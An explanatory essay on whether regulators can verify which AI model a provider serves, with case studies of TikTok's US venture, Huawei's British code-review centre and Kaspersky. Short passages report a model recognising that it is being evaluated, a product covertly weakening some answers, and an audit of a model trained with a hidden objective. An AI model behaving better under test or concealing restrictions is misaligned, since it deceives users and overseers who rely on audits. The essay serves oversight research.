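# Can a third party verify and control an AI model it does not own?

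## What has to be shown, and to whom

In third-party verification of an AI model, someone other than the model's owner tries to establish which model a service is running. An auditor examines one model on one date, but users get whatever the company later serves them over the internet, from computers that neither they nor the auditor can inspect. Some laws already rely on such audits, including a New York City rule that has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. The result counts as evidence for up to a year.

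In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit result still holds after a year. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, then tried to repeat the test a year later. The providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer on the platform that had offered it. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed. The extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the original amount. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object".

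Suppose a regulator audits a chatbot in March and finds it acceptable. In June it wants to know whether the public still gets the same model. This involves four parties. The owner holds the rights to the model and usually developed it. The operator runs it for users, the host supplies the computers, and the verifier (here the regulator) wants proof of what is running. One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, owns and operates them, and also offers them through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Facchini reached the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek through a separate platform, Together AI.

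The verifier could be a regulator, a customer, a hired auditor or a cloud host, and they differ greatly in how much they can see. A regulator may have the legal power to demand files and logs, while a customer sees only the model's replies. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking coding assistants, assumes that the provider controls everything behind the service and that the auditor sees only what any client receives.

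### Two claims that are easy to run together

Verification means showing that the running model is the audited one. Control means that the model cannot change without the verifier's consent and that the verifier can have it stopped.

A regulator can have verification or control without the other. If it discovers on 3 June that the operator swapped the model in April, verification has worked, but the discovery alone does not oblige the operator to swap it back. The opposite happened in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government stopped the models without having to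 establish which files were running, but it relied on Anthropic, their owner, to comply with the order.

Requiring a third party's consent to changes is the more demanding half of control, and it depends on verification. A veto over updates is of little use to a regulator that cannot tell whether the model has been updated.

### What "the same model" consists of

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together with the code that uses them, they determine what the model does. A company stores them as ordinary but very large files.

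The served configuration is everything else that shapes the output. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), filters that block some requests or answers, and the numerical precision of the arithmetic. It also includes the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each word, and the routing, the rules for which model answers which request.

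Source code is the text that programmers write and reviewers read. A tool converts it into the compiled program, the machine-readable version that the computer runs. The audited model is the exact set of weights, code and served configuration that the auditor examined in March.

Much of what a regulator cares about can be outside the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic also found in testing that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. It addressed this largely by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai service, so another product that ran the same weights without that prompt would not have the fix.

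*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) separates an audit of a model from an audit of a deployed system. The same weights can behave differently depending on the provider, region, user group or date. Different weights can also behave similarly under suitable settings, so a chatbot that seems the same in June as it did in March may be running a different model.

### Hashes and signatures

The basic tool for fixing a file is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file's contents. A toy version is enough to show how it works. Take a model with only four weights: 3, 1, 4 and 2. Multiply the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, add up the results, and keep the last two digits:

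3 + 2 + 12 + 8 = 25

The regulator records the fingerprint, 25, in March. If someone later changes the third weight from 4 to 5, the sum becomes 28, and the regulator can tell that the weights have changed. Suppose instead that the operator leaves the weights alone but changes the system prompt from an instruction to refuse medical questions to an instruction to answer everything. The fingerprint of the weights is still 25, although users get a very different chatbot.

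The toy hash also gives 25 for the weights 5, 0, 4 and 2, so a cheat could swap them in unnoticed. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the properties an approved function should have, including that it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output. Two files with the same hash can therefore be treated as identical for practical purposes.

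The regulator can also hash the system prompt, filters and settings if it knows they exist and can see them. Facchini could do this only for the study's own prompts, which were identical to the last byte in September 2025 and September 2026. This ruled out the prompts as the cause of the changed results, but what had changed on the provider's side remained unknown.

A digital signature is the electronic counterpart of a written one. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it gives assurance that the named signatory signed the information and that the information has not changed since. The regulator might sign its list of March hashes so that nobody can later add another unnoticed. An operator can still sign a false statement.

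### The links that must all hold

For the March audit to tell a user anything about the chatbot in June, five things have to be true together:

1. The audited files are fixed, so that there is an exact record of what the regulator examined.
2. The running program was built from the source code that the reviewers read.
3. The files loaded into the machine are the audited ones.
4. Every user request reaches them.
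5. Updates go through the same check before they reach users.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) covered parts of this. It described early work on confirming that the weights in use match the ones that were audited, and listed as an open question how to prevent filters from being removed from a model.

Hashes establish the first link. Linking the source code to the program takes another step, because a reviewer can read every line of source code and still have only the operator's word that the running program came from it. A reproducible build removes that dependence. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate a bit-by-bit identical program. The reviewer can therefore compile the code independently and compare hashes. Weights don't need this step because the regulator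 can directly examine and hash the file that the program is supposed to load.

Establishing that the program actually loads that file is harder. A correct hash for a file on disk does not show what is in the machine's memory, and the machine's administrator can normally change both. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory, even from that administrator. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software the machine loaded into the TEE. The verifier compares it with a reference value, the hash expected if the approved software is running.

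*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the common terms for such checks. An "attester" (the chatbot's server) produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" acts on the result. The regulator would probably be both verifier and relying party, and members of the public who trust its finding would also be relying parties. An "endorser", typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce honest evidence. Because the verifier has to trust that manufacturer, attestation moves much of the trust from the operator to the manufacturer, which helps if the operator is the one under suspicion.

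A machine can meet all of these requirements even if some users' requests never reach it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When a request touches on certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company tells users when it does. A regulator can audit both models and a declared rule like this one. Undeclared changes are the problem, and they can occur without a second model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the first version of Fable 5 weakened some answers about AI development without telling the user, until criticism led Anthropic to make the restriction visible.

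Model updates cause trouble even when everyone is honest. Facchini reviewed the terms and documentation of six providers and found no contract that guarantees a stable model. The providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its replies, which identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. It says the infrastructure settings may change a few times a year. The fingerprint can warn customers of a change, but it doesn't help against an operator who wants to hide one, because the operator issues it.

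A ban on all changes would not be sensible either. Fable 5 came back in July with unchanged weights and a new safety classifier. Anthropic reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the bypass technique that led to the government's order, but that it also flags more harmless coding requests by mistake. A regulator would want to examine that change and might well approve it.

*CertClaim* makes the permitted deployments part of the claim, then tests whether any of them explains all the evidence. According to the paper, existing methods either flag honest providers for permitted changes or miss altered versions of the claimed model. For the regulator, this means the March approval has to state which settings may vary and which changes need fresh consent. The timing of checks matters too, because a match on 10 June does not show what users got in May.

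### Where control could come from

Escrow is the deposit of code or weights with a neutral holder, who releases or uses them only under agreed conditions. The holder can keep a reference copy of the March model for later comparison, which helps verification, and can also control which version goes into service if the agreement allows it. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its models for the company's lifetime, which Facchini records, is not escrow, because Anthropic keeps the weights itself rather than depositing them with a neutral holder.

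Attestation can also support control by determining which devices receive the key to an encrypted model. Birkholz and colleagues describe a model that is stored on a device in encrypted form, with the key released only after the device has passed attestation. Whoever holds the key can refuse it to a machine with the wrong software. In their example, though, the key holder is a manufacturer protecting its model from its own customers. A regulator has nearly the reverse problem, since it wants protection against the party that would ordinarily hold the key.

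### Why it matters who owns the model

The owner of an AI model may be the party under suspicion, so its own certificate is a weaker starting point than a maker's certificate is for most products. The owner also writes the updates, so any system of consent has to work on the owner's releases, often on the owner's schedule. And the owner knows the system best, including which filters and routing rules exist, while the regulator knows only those it has been shown or has found.

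None of this requires bad intent, because providers compete on capability and cost, as Facchini observes, and so constantly have reasons to retrain, redirect and retire their models. If the operator is a licensee, it may answer to the regulator for a system that the provider changes without the operator seeing.

Verification takes much more work when the verifier has to allow for deceit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors test for a few weeks and largely take the company's word. The second level takes months and adds checks that the audited model is the deployed one, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Only the fourth level is meant to rule out deliberate deception, using methods that include hardware attestation. In January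 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the fourth level infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### What a perfect match leaves open

If every link holds and the June model has exactly the same weights as the March model, the March audit's conclusion still applies, but the June model also has any faults the auditor missed. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit at the lowest level cannot detect capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out, or anything the company has set out to conceal.

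A model that recognises a test could behave better in it than in public use. Comparing files would not reveal this, because the files would be the same in both settings. In its testing, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised at significant rates that it was being evaluated, though its output did not always mention this.

A failed match is equally limited as evidence about the audit's findings. In Facchini's study, the preference for founders from elite universities appeared in every model at every date, including the successors of the retired models. Its size and form varied between models. In one successor, it appeared mainly in the decision whether to invest at all.

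## TikTok since 2026: a licensed algorithm retrained in Oracle's cloud

On 22 January 2026, TikTok's US operations moved to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC (USDS stands for US Data Security). A 2024 law had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to give up control of the app in the United States or see it banned. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) notes that the outcome looks a lot like Project Texas, a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Under that plan, the US company Oracle was to host the app and inspect its code. The 2026 deal adds new owners and a promise to retrain the algorithm that chooses which videos people see.

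### Who owns and runs what

ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the venture, according to the founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The private equity firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi investment group MGX and Oracle hold 15% each, and smaller investors have the remaining 35.1%. One of the 2024 law's tests for foreign control is a stake of at least 20%, and ByteDance's stake is just below that. The seven directors include Shou Chew, who runs TikTok globally, and Kenneth Glueck, an Oracle executive.

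The venture is responsible for US user data, the algorithm and content moderation. TikTok's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the US, and keeps the US app working as part of the worldwide one. In December 2025, sources told Reuters that a ByteDance-controlled company would earn the US revenue and pass a portion to the venture for its technology and data services, according to Oman Observer's *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?* If so, the venture gets its income from a company controlled by ByteDance, whose influence it is meant to keep out.

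The founding announcement does not mention a licence, but Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote in a letter to the venture on 29 May that ByteDance had agreed to license its algorithm to it. He asked for a copy of the agreement and whether ByteDance had handed over the source code once or would continue to monitor and oversee it. Under a continuing arrangement, ByteDance could supply every later version rather than only the first, and the Chinese government might have a say, because it has had approval rights over exports of algorithms and source code since 2020.

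ByteDance therefore owns the original algorithm, the venture is the operator, and Oracle is the host, but the verifier is harder to identify.

### What retraining changes

The venture promises to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data in Oracle's cloud. A recommendation algorithm includes a model whose weights are learned from records of what people watched, liked or skipped. Retraining repeats that process on chosen data and produces new weights.

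Retraining is an attractive means of control because the venture can replace ByteDance's weights with its own instead of having to check them for a hidden slant. Nobody can find such a slant by reading through the weights the way a programmer reads source code.

But the weights are only part of the system. Suppose a model scores each video by adding its match with the user's interests, given a weight of 2, to its popularity, given a weight of 1. Video A has a match of 4 and a popularity of 1, and video B has a match of 1 and a popularity of 3. A scores 9 and B scores 5, so the user sees A first. Retraining on US data then changes the weights to 1 and 3. A now scores 7 and B scores 10, so B should come first.

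Suppose the code around the model halves the score of any video on a certain topic, and B is about that topic. B's score drops to 5, and the user still sees A first. The retraining worked as intended, but it didn't affect this rule, which is in the code rather than the weights. Only someone who examined the code or tested the whole system would find it.

The model's architecture, which determines which signals the model takes in and how it combines them, also stays the same unless someone redesigns it. Real systems have many more steps than the toy one. Markey asked whether the licence covers the functions that pick candidate videos, filter out ineligible ones, classify content, rank it and assemble the feed. If the venture retrains only the ranking model, that model can still rank only the videos that the earlier steps let through.

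If the venture retrains the model from ByteDance's weights, some of what the model learned earlier may survive. Even if the venture starts from scratch, the US data partly reflect ByteDance's algorithm, because it selected what users were watching. Markey asked whether the retraining would cover the whole core system, which data it would use and when it would finish. He requested answers by 18 June, but the venture does not appear to have published any.

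Retraining also makes verification harder in one respect, because every round requires a new audit and a new hash. The hash cannot show that the weights came from the promised data and process, so someone has to watch the retraining or repeat it. If ByteDance later supplies a new version, both the code review and the retraining may have to start over.

### Oracle as reviewer and part-owner

TikTok told Maryland's legislature in 2024 that, under Project Texas, only code that Oracle had reviewed was supposed to run. In September 2025, a White House official said Oracle would audit the algorithm under the new deal, according to AllSides' *TikTok algorithm to be retrained on US user data under Trump deal*.

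Oracle's role sounds smaller in the founding announcement. The venture itself will review and validate source code "on an ongoing basis", and Oracle, its "Trusted Security Partner", will assist. In a second letter on 29 May, Markey (2026) asked Oracle whether its employees would review any code and whether it would check that the retraining had taken place. He wrote that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings.

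On a favourable reading, Oracle's 15% stake gives it more reason to inspect closely, and more power to act, than a hired inspector would have. Oracle would lose money and reputation if ByteDance were caught steering the US feed, and one of its executives sits on the board, which can demand changes. A hired inspector could mainly report what it found.

The unfavourable reading is that Oracle would also lose money by reporting a serious problem. A public finding of manipulation could get the app banned, and Oracle would then lose the value of its stake and a large hosting customer. Oracle already had part of this conflict before the deal, because it hosted TikTok, but the stake makes it bigger.

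Which reading is more convincing depends on who is under suspicion. If it is ByteDance, Oracle is like a buyer inspecting a supplier's goods, which is sensible. If the worry is that the venture's new owners might slant the feed, Oracle is checking a company it partly owns, and its review gives outsiders little assurance.

Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone, or prevent updates that come from the intellectual property ByteDance has kept. The contracts that could settle this are not public. Time is also a constraint. Markey cited Oracle's reported estimate that a full code review would take three years, and pointed out that an urgent security fix would force the venture to choose between reviewing it thoroughly and releasing it quickly.

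### What the public assurance rests on

The fullest official account of the safeguards comes from a legal opinion about government devices. A 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices, and the White House wanted to know whether the ban still applied after the deal. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (16 July 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that it did not.

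On 3 February, the office advised that the ban would no longer apply if the facts showed that the old risks were gone. On 6 March, the venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, sent the White House a letter describing the safeguards. Four days later, the office advised that the letter's representations met that condition.

Tirol wrote that the venture operates independently of ByteDance, that it is retraining the algorithm, and that outside cybersecurity experts audit and certify its privacy and security programme. The office cites only this letter for its account of the algorithm, the data safeguards and the audits, and does not cite an audit report or a technical inspection by the government.

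The Office of Legal Counsel used the retraining to argue that ByteDance had not "developed" the new TikTok, since the venture was revising the app's most critical software component. It did not discuss the licence. The opinion's opening summary says the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but the passage quoted from Tirol's letter describes work in progress. The office acknowledged that its reading of the law "could be called into question" if the facts turned out to be different.

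On 10 August, the White House budget director lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) did this in three sentences and gave the legal opinion as the only reason. The public case for allowing TikTok back on federal phones therefore traces back to a letter from the venture's own lawyer. The government may have better evidence it has not released. The 2024 law required an interagency process before the President could approve the deal, and that process may have included technical work.

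The venture has published one certificate. In April 2026 it gained ISO/IEC 27001:2022 certification, as Social Media Today reported. This international standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages and improves its information security. The certificate is relevant to whether outsiders can get at user data, but it does not cover what the recommendation algorithm promotes, whether the running code matches the reviewed code, or whether the retraining has happened.

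As of early December 2026, no audit report, test result or finding by Oracle appears to be public. Other documents add little. HaystackID, a company that inspects the security of TikTok's US data unit, has written on its own site that the unit met key compliance milestones while reviews continued. TikTok USDS Joint Venture's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, deals with terms of service and covers the second half of 2025, before the venture existed.

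Congress has had little more success getting answers. The venture agreed to send its security chief, Will Farrell, to a public meeting of the House Select Committee on China on 15 September to explain how it protects the algorithm from Chinese influence, but it withdrew on 27 August. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told Levine (2026), in *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*, that the company had cited unrelated litigation over child safety. TikTok is now due to appear on 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026).

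Tech Policy Press' *Mandated TikTok transparency is needed to protect US users* proposes that an independent annual report assess how separate the venture actually is from ByteDance, and that vetted researchers get access to study what the platform promotes. The researchers could detect some kinds of slant without seeing the code, but they would not learn which model produced the slant.

### The allegations in Tan v. Trump

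A lawsuit disputes the account in Tirol's letter. Two software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, sued the President and the Attorney General in March 2026 in the federal appeals court in Washington. They own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta, and argue that the deal broke the 2024 law, which bars any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. A former ByteDance employee joined them under the name John Doe.

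Tan, Reid and Doe allege in their amended petition, attached to *Procedural Motions*, that the venture and ByteDance still share software systems, AI models and staff. They say the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app and relies on ByteDance's. They also allege that it uses ByteDance's legal, privacy and audit staff. If it does share audit staff, that would weaken any assurance that depends on the venture's internal checks.

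They also allege that the venture's data scientists work with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of US user data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance. Tirol's letter does not directly contradict this. She wrote that outside ByteDance staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the secure environment. The venture's own employees could run the searches and send out combined results without breaking that rule.

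None of this has been proved. Doe's sworn statement covers only his background and his fear of retaliation by the Chinese government, so it is not yet testimony about shared models or staff. He also says that he lost his job because of the deal and that it reduced the value of his ByteDance stock.

Some of the claims are easier to check. Tan and colleagues point out that the Apple and Google stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as the app's publisher, and that its Apple identification number is the same in the US as in many other countries. This is evidence of a shared app, but it reveals little about the recommendation model, which runs on servers. They also quote TikTok's 2024 argument that moving all code development to a new owner would be "impossible as a technological matter" and that new engineers would need years to learn the code. TikTok was fighting the law at the time, so it had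 a strong incentive to make separation sound difficult.

The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether the companies share anything. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government argues that the petitioners lack standing, meaning a legally sufficient injury of their own, and that they sued too late. The law allows 90 days to sue. The government counts from the President's order of 25 September 2025, 161 days before the suit was filed, while the petitioners count from the closing of the deal on 22 January 2026, 42 days before it was filed.

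TikTok is not a defendant and does not appear to have responded to the specific allegations. PYMNTS reported in July that TikTok has denied in general terms that it shares US data with China.

On 20 July, the court left the government's motion to the panel of judges that will hear the case. It later gave the government until 20 October to file an index of the official record, meaning the documents behind the decision. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing, with no winner and no relief granted.

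## Source-code review centres: does the reviewed code match the running code?

Oracle has published no findings from its review of TikTok's code, but a similar review in Britain is much better documented. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined software from the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei that British phone and broadband companies used or planned to use. An Oversight Board published seven annual reports on this work between 2015 and 2021. For most of the centre's first decade, reviewers could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

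### Paid by Huawei, supervised by GCHQ

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. Huawei funded it and employed all its staff. In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee worried that this amounted to self-policing, as Engadget reported in *UK report concludes Huawei's no threat to national security* (2015).

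The government set up the Oversight Board the following year. Its chair was a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Other members came from government, Huawei and the telecoms operators. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed.

GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also approved the centre's programme of work. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. When the centre needed a new managing director, Huawei drafted the job specification and GCHQ agreed it. A GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, which included Huawei's global head of cyber security, and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen. The Board's *Annual Report 2016* describes the new director as a former Microsoft executive who already held the necessary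 clearance.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year at the government's expense and repeatedly found no major concerns. The audits did not cover the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ assessed, or whether the whole arrangement was suitable.

Huawei could still delay the centre's work. In 2020 it missed the agreed delivery date for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested, and the auditors had reported similar delays before. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine that year. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the Board insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose, but concluded that the centre had remained independent.

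### What the reviewers could see and what they found

The reviewers worked with Huawei's source code in a secure building. They tested some products in isolation and others in a copy of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible. The products had too much code to read line by line, so the centre wrote its own tools to scan it. In 2019, with about 39 staff, the centre completed 42 product evaluations.

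When the reviewers found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected its networks. The Board's *Annual Report 2020* mentions such a delay in 2019.

In 2016 the Board advised the government that the centre had done its part in showing that the risks were under control, and its 2017 report reached the same overall conclusion. But in its *Annual Report 2018*, the Board offered "only limited assurance", and it repeated that judgement in 2019 and 2020.

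The code was often poor. In 2018, the reviewers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, they found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later version had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

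They also found misleading code. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe versions of certain memory functions. In some places, the code called a function with "safe" in its name, but a line elsewhere redirected the call to the unsafe version. The Board wrote in its *Annual Report 2019* that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The NCSC did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. This is somewhat reassuring, but a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake and would be easy to hide among hundreds of real ones.

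The centre could not veto a product when it found problems. The Board described an operator that installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation. The operator was expected to move to a version that the centre could evaluate, but had not done so a year later. The NCSC had more power in serious cases, and in 2019 it required Huawei to fix critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment. Huawei did so on time, but the fix added a command that could switch off some of the product's other protections. Approving one version therefore provides little assurance if nobody checks the next one.

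### Matching the code to the installed program

The centre tried to compile the reviewed code and compare the result with Huawei's official release, to show that the code produced the installed software. The Board called this binary equivalence. It is a looser standard than a reproducible build, because the centre's version could differ from Huawei's as long as the reviewers could explain the differences.

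Suppose the reviewers compile the same code at 9:00 and again at 9:05, and the compiler writes the time into the program. The two programs behave identically, but their hashes differ. The hashes would also differ if someone had added a back door. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewers have to remove the timestamp or find and explain every difference.

Large commercial systems have many such differences. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the computer that runs the build, the build tools, and the design of the software itself.

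In Huawei's case, a more basic problem was that the centre did not have all the code, so its first attempt to show binary equivalence, in 2011, failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered the code again during 2017. The Board noted that every new package contained more code than the last. The centre had therefore been reviewing incomplete code for several years, and it discovered this by trying to rebuild the products.

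Even with the full code, the builds did not match. The centre found old source code and leftovers from previous builds on the machines Huawei used to compile its software. Some compilers gave different results from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and the centre could not easily recreate many build environments. The NCSC had first demanded better record-keeping for code and tools in 2010. When the centre set out many of these problems in 2016, Huawei rejected its findings.

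Huawei and the centre tried to fix four products first. By mid-2018 they could repeatably build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on software that the operators' networks did not have. Huawei delivered versions of the other three during 2018, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of the year. The Board then questioned whether the work was worth continuing before Huawei had rebuilt its whole process.

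The results improved in 2019, when the centre verified eight product builds. The Board accepted this as evidence that the reviewers had inspected those specific products. But Huawei had achieved the matches through a special project for Britain rather than its normal development process, and the NCSC doubted that the matches would last. The centre also had to analyse the code separately for each of four British operators, which were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station.

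Huawei provided eight matching builds in 2020 as well, though the Board did not say whether these were new products or later versions of the same ones. The company promised binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, but the public record ends at about that time.

A successful match would have shown only that the reviewers had read the right code. They could still have missed flaws in it, and the Board stressed that linking source code to a binary "in no way confers an assurance" about quality or security.

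The review was useful even without a match between the reviewed code and the running code. The reviewers found real vulnerabilities, and they understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well, so the Board could offer limited assurance. But the Board could not assure the government that the reviewers had examined everything in that equipment, or that the risks from new products would be manageable.

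Most of this difficulty came from the way Huawei made its software. Adoptium, a project that distributes the programming platform Java, planned for outside checks. Its *Eclipse Temurin Reproducible Verification Builds* (2026) describes how anyone can rebuild an official release and compare their copy with it byte for byte. They still have to get the source code and tools from places they trust.

*Attestable builds* (2025) proposes building software that is hard to reproduce inside a trusted execution environment, which produces evidence of which source code went in and which program came out. An outsider can check that evidence without repeating the build, but has to trust the hardware. This might have helped with Huawei's inconsistent compilers, but it would not have improved the code itself.

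### What became of the centre

In July 2020, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027, Computer Weekly reported in *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices*. The immediate cause was a change in US sanctions. Huawei had begun replacing American components, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the new products. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision.

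The US trade restrictions also applied to the review centre, because it was part of Huawei UK, and they delayed some of its tools and equipment. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei's Chinese parent still indirectly owned.

The June 2021 report appears to be the last published. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites the Telegraph's claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to withhold the next one. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the centre was still operating in Banbury at that point, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports.

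The government has since ended the oversight committee's work. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it. Those arrangements may well be effective, but outsiders no longer get the annual account of what the review could and could not establish.

### Microsoft and Kaspersky

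Microsoft has also given governments controlled access to the source code of Windows and other products, through its Government Security Program, since 2003. It later opened transparency centres where officials can inspect the code. Reading the code there does not show that the copy of Windows on a ministry's computers was built from that code. China joined the programme in 2003, but in 2014 it still barred Windows 8 from new government computers.

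The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky announced its own transparency centres in October 2017, a month after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products. The first centre opened in Zurich in 2018. Kaspersky lets visitors examine its source code, software updates and the rules its products use to detect threats. Visitors can also compile the code and compare the result with the released software, which addresses the problem that delayed the British centre for years.

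Kaspersky's review centre in Zurich did not satisfy the United States. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the sale of the company's antivirus software. It was concerned that the Russian government could direct the company, and concluded that nothing short of a ban would deal with the risk. A visitor to the centre can establish that one release matches its source code, but antivirus software updates constantly, so a match today gives little assurance about an update the Russian government might demand later.

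### What carries over to AI models

A regulator could similarly send programmers to read the code around an AI model. That code loads the weights, applies the filters and decides which model answers each request. A careful reviewer could find a rule that sent some users to a different model and ask what it was for. The British experience suggests the regulator should insist on the complete code and a repeatable build from the start. Fixing the build later took Huawei and the centre years, even with skilled reviewers and the support of a government agency.

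Comparing the reviewers' build with the installed program would be harder for a chatbot. Huawei's equipment was in British operators' networks, so there was a copy of the installed program in the country. A regulator usually has no copy of the program behind a chatbot.

The NCSC wanted the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years. AI models may not last that long, as Facchini found, and companies can change a system prompt or filter in an afternoon.

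Weights need no compiling, so a hash is enough to identify them, but a regulator cannot tell what they are intended to do by reading them. If source code contains an instruction to treat one group of users differently, a programmer can find it, even if a misleading name makes it harder to spot. In a model, the same behaviour may come from a great many numbers acting together, none of which means anything alone. The closest equivalents to source code are the training data and the training program, but these do not specify what the model will learn.

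Researchers can find some hidden behaviour by other means. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams, which had access to the weights and training data, found the goal by combining several methods, including tools that pick out meaningful patterns in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model and study its answers, and did not find the goal.

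This is encouraging for a regulator that can demand full access. But the teams were examining a model in which the researchers had planted something. A regulator that finds nothing in a real model cannot tell whether the model is clean or the regulator's own methods have failed. Huawei's reviewers also couldn't be sure they had found every flaw, but they could at least read the code they were checking.

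## Escrowed weights, outside hosting and resident assessors

The reviewers in Banbury had Huawei's code and could test its equipment, but a regulator that wants to check a chatbot usually has neither the model's files nor the machines it runs on. It could ask a neutral party to keep a copy of the model, require a company other than the owner to run it, or put assessors in the owner's offices. These arrangements differ in who can change the model, who can stop it, and who would notice a change.

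### A copy in escrow

Software escrow mostly protects customers. Suppose a hospital buys its scheduling program from a small company and worries that the company will go bankrupt. The hospital, the company and an escrow agent sign a contract. The company deposits its source code and build instructions with the agent and adds each new version as it comes out. If the company fails or stops maintaining the program, the agent releases the deposit, and the hospital can hire someone else to keep the program working.

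A deposit is of little use if something is missing, so customers can pay the agent to test it. The simplest test checks that the files are readable and match the list in the contract. A stricter test compiles the code. The British reviewers did not discover that Huawei's code was incomplete until they tried to build it. The strictest test compares the compiled program with the one the hospital uses.

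For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, the code that runs them and the served configuration. Storing all this is easy, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. Testing it is more expensive, because the agent has to run the model. A chip with 100 gigabytes of memory holds a tenth of those weights, so the agent needs at least ten such chips working together. The agent could then ask the copy the auditor's March questions and check whether the answers match those from March.

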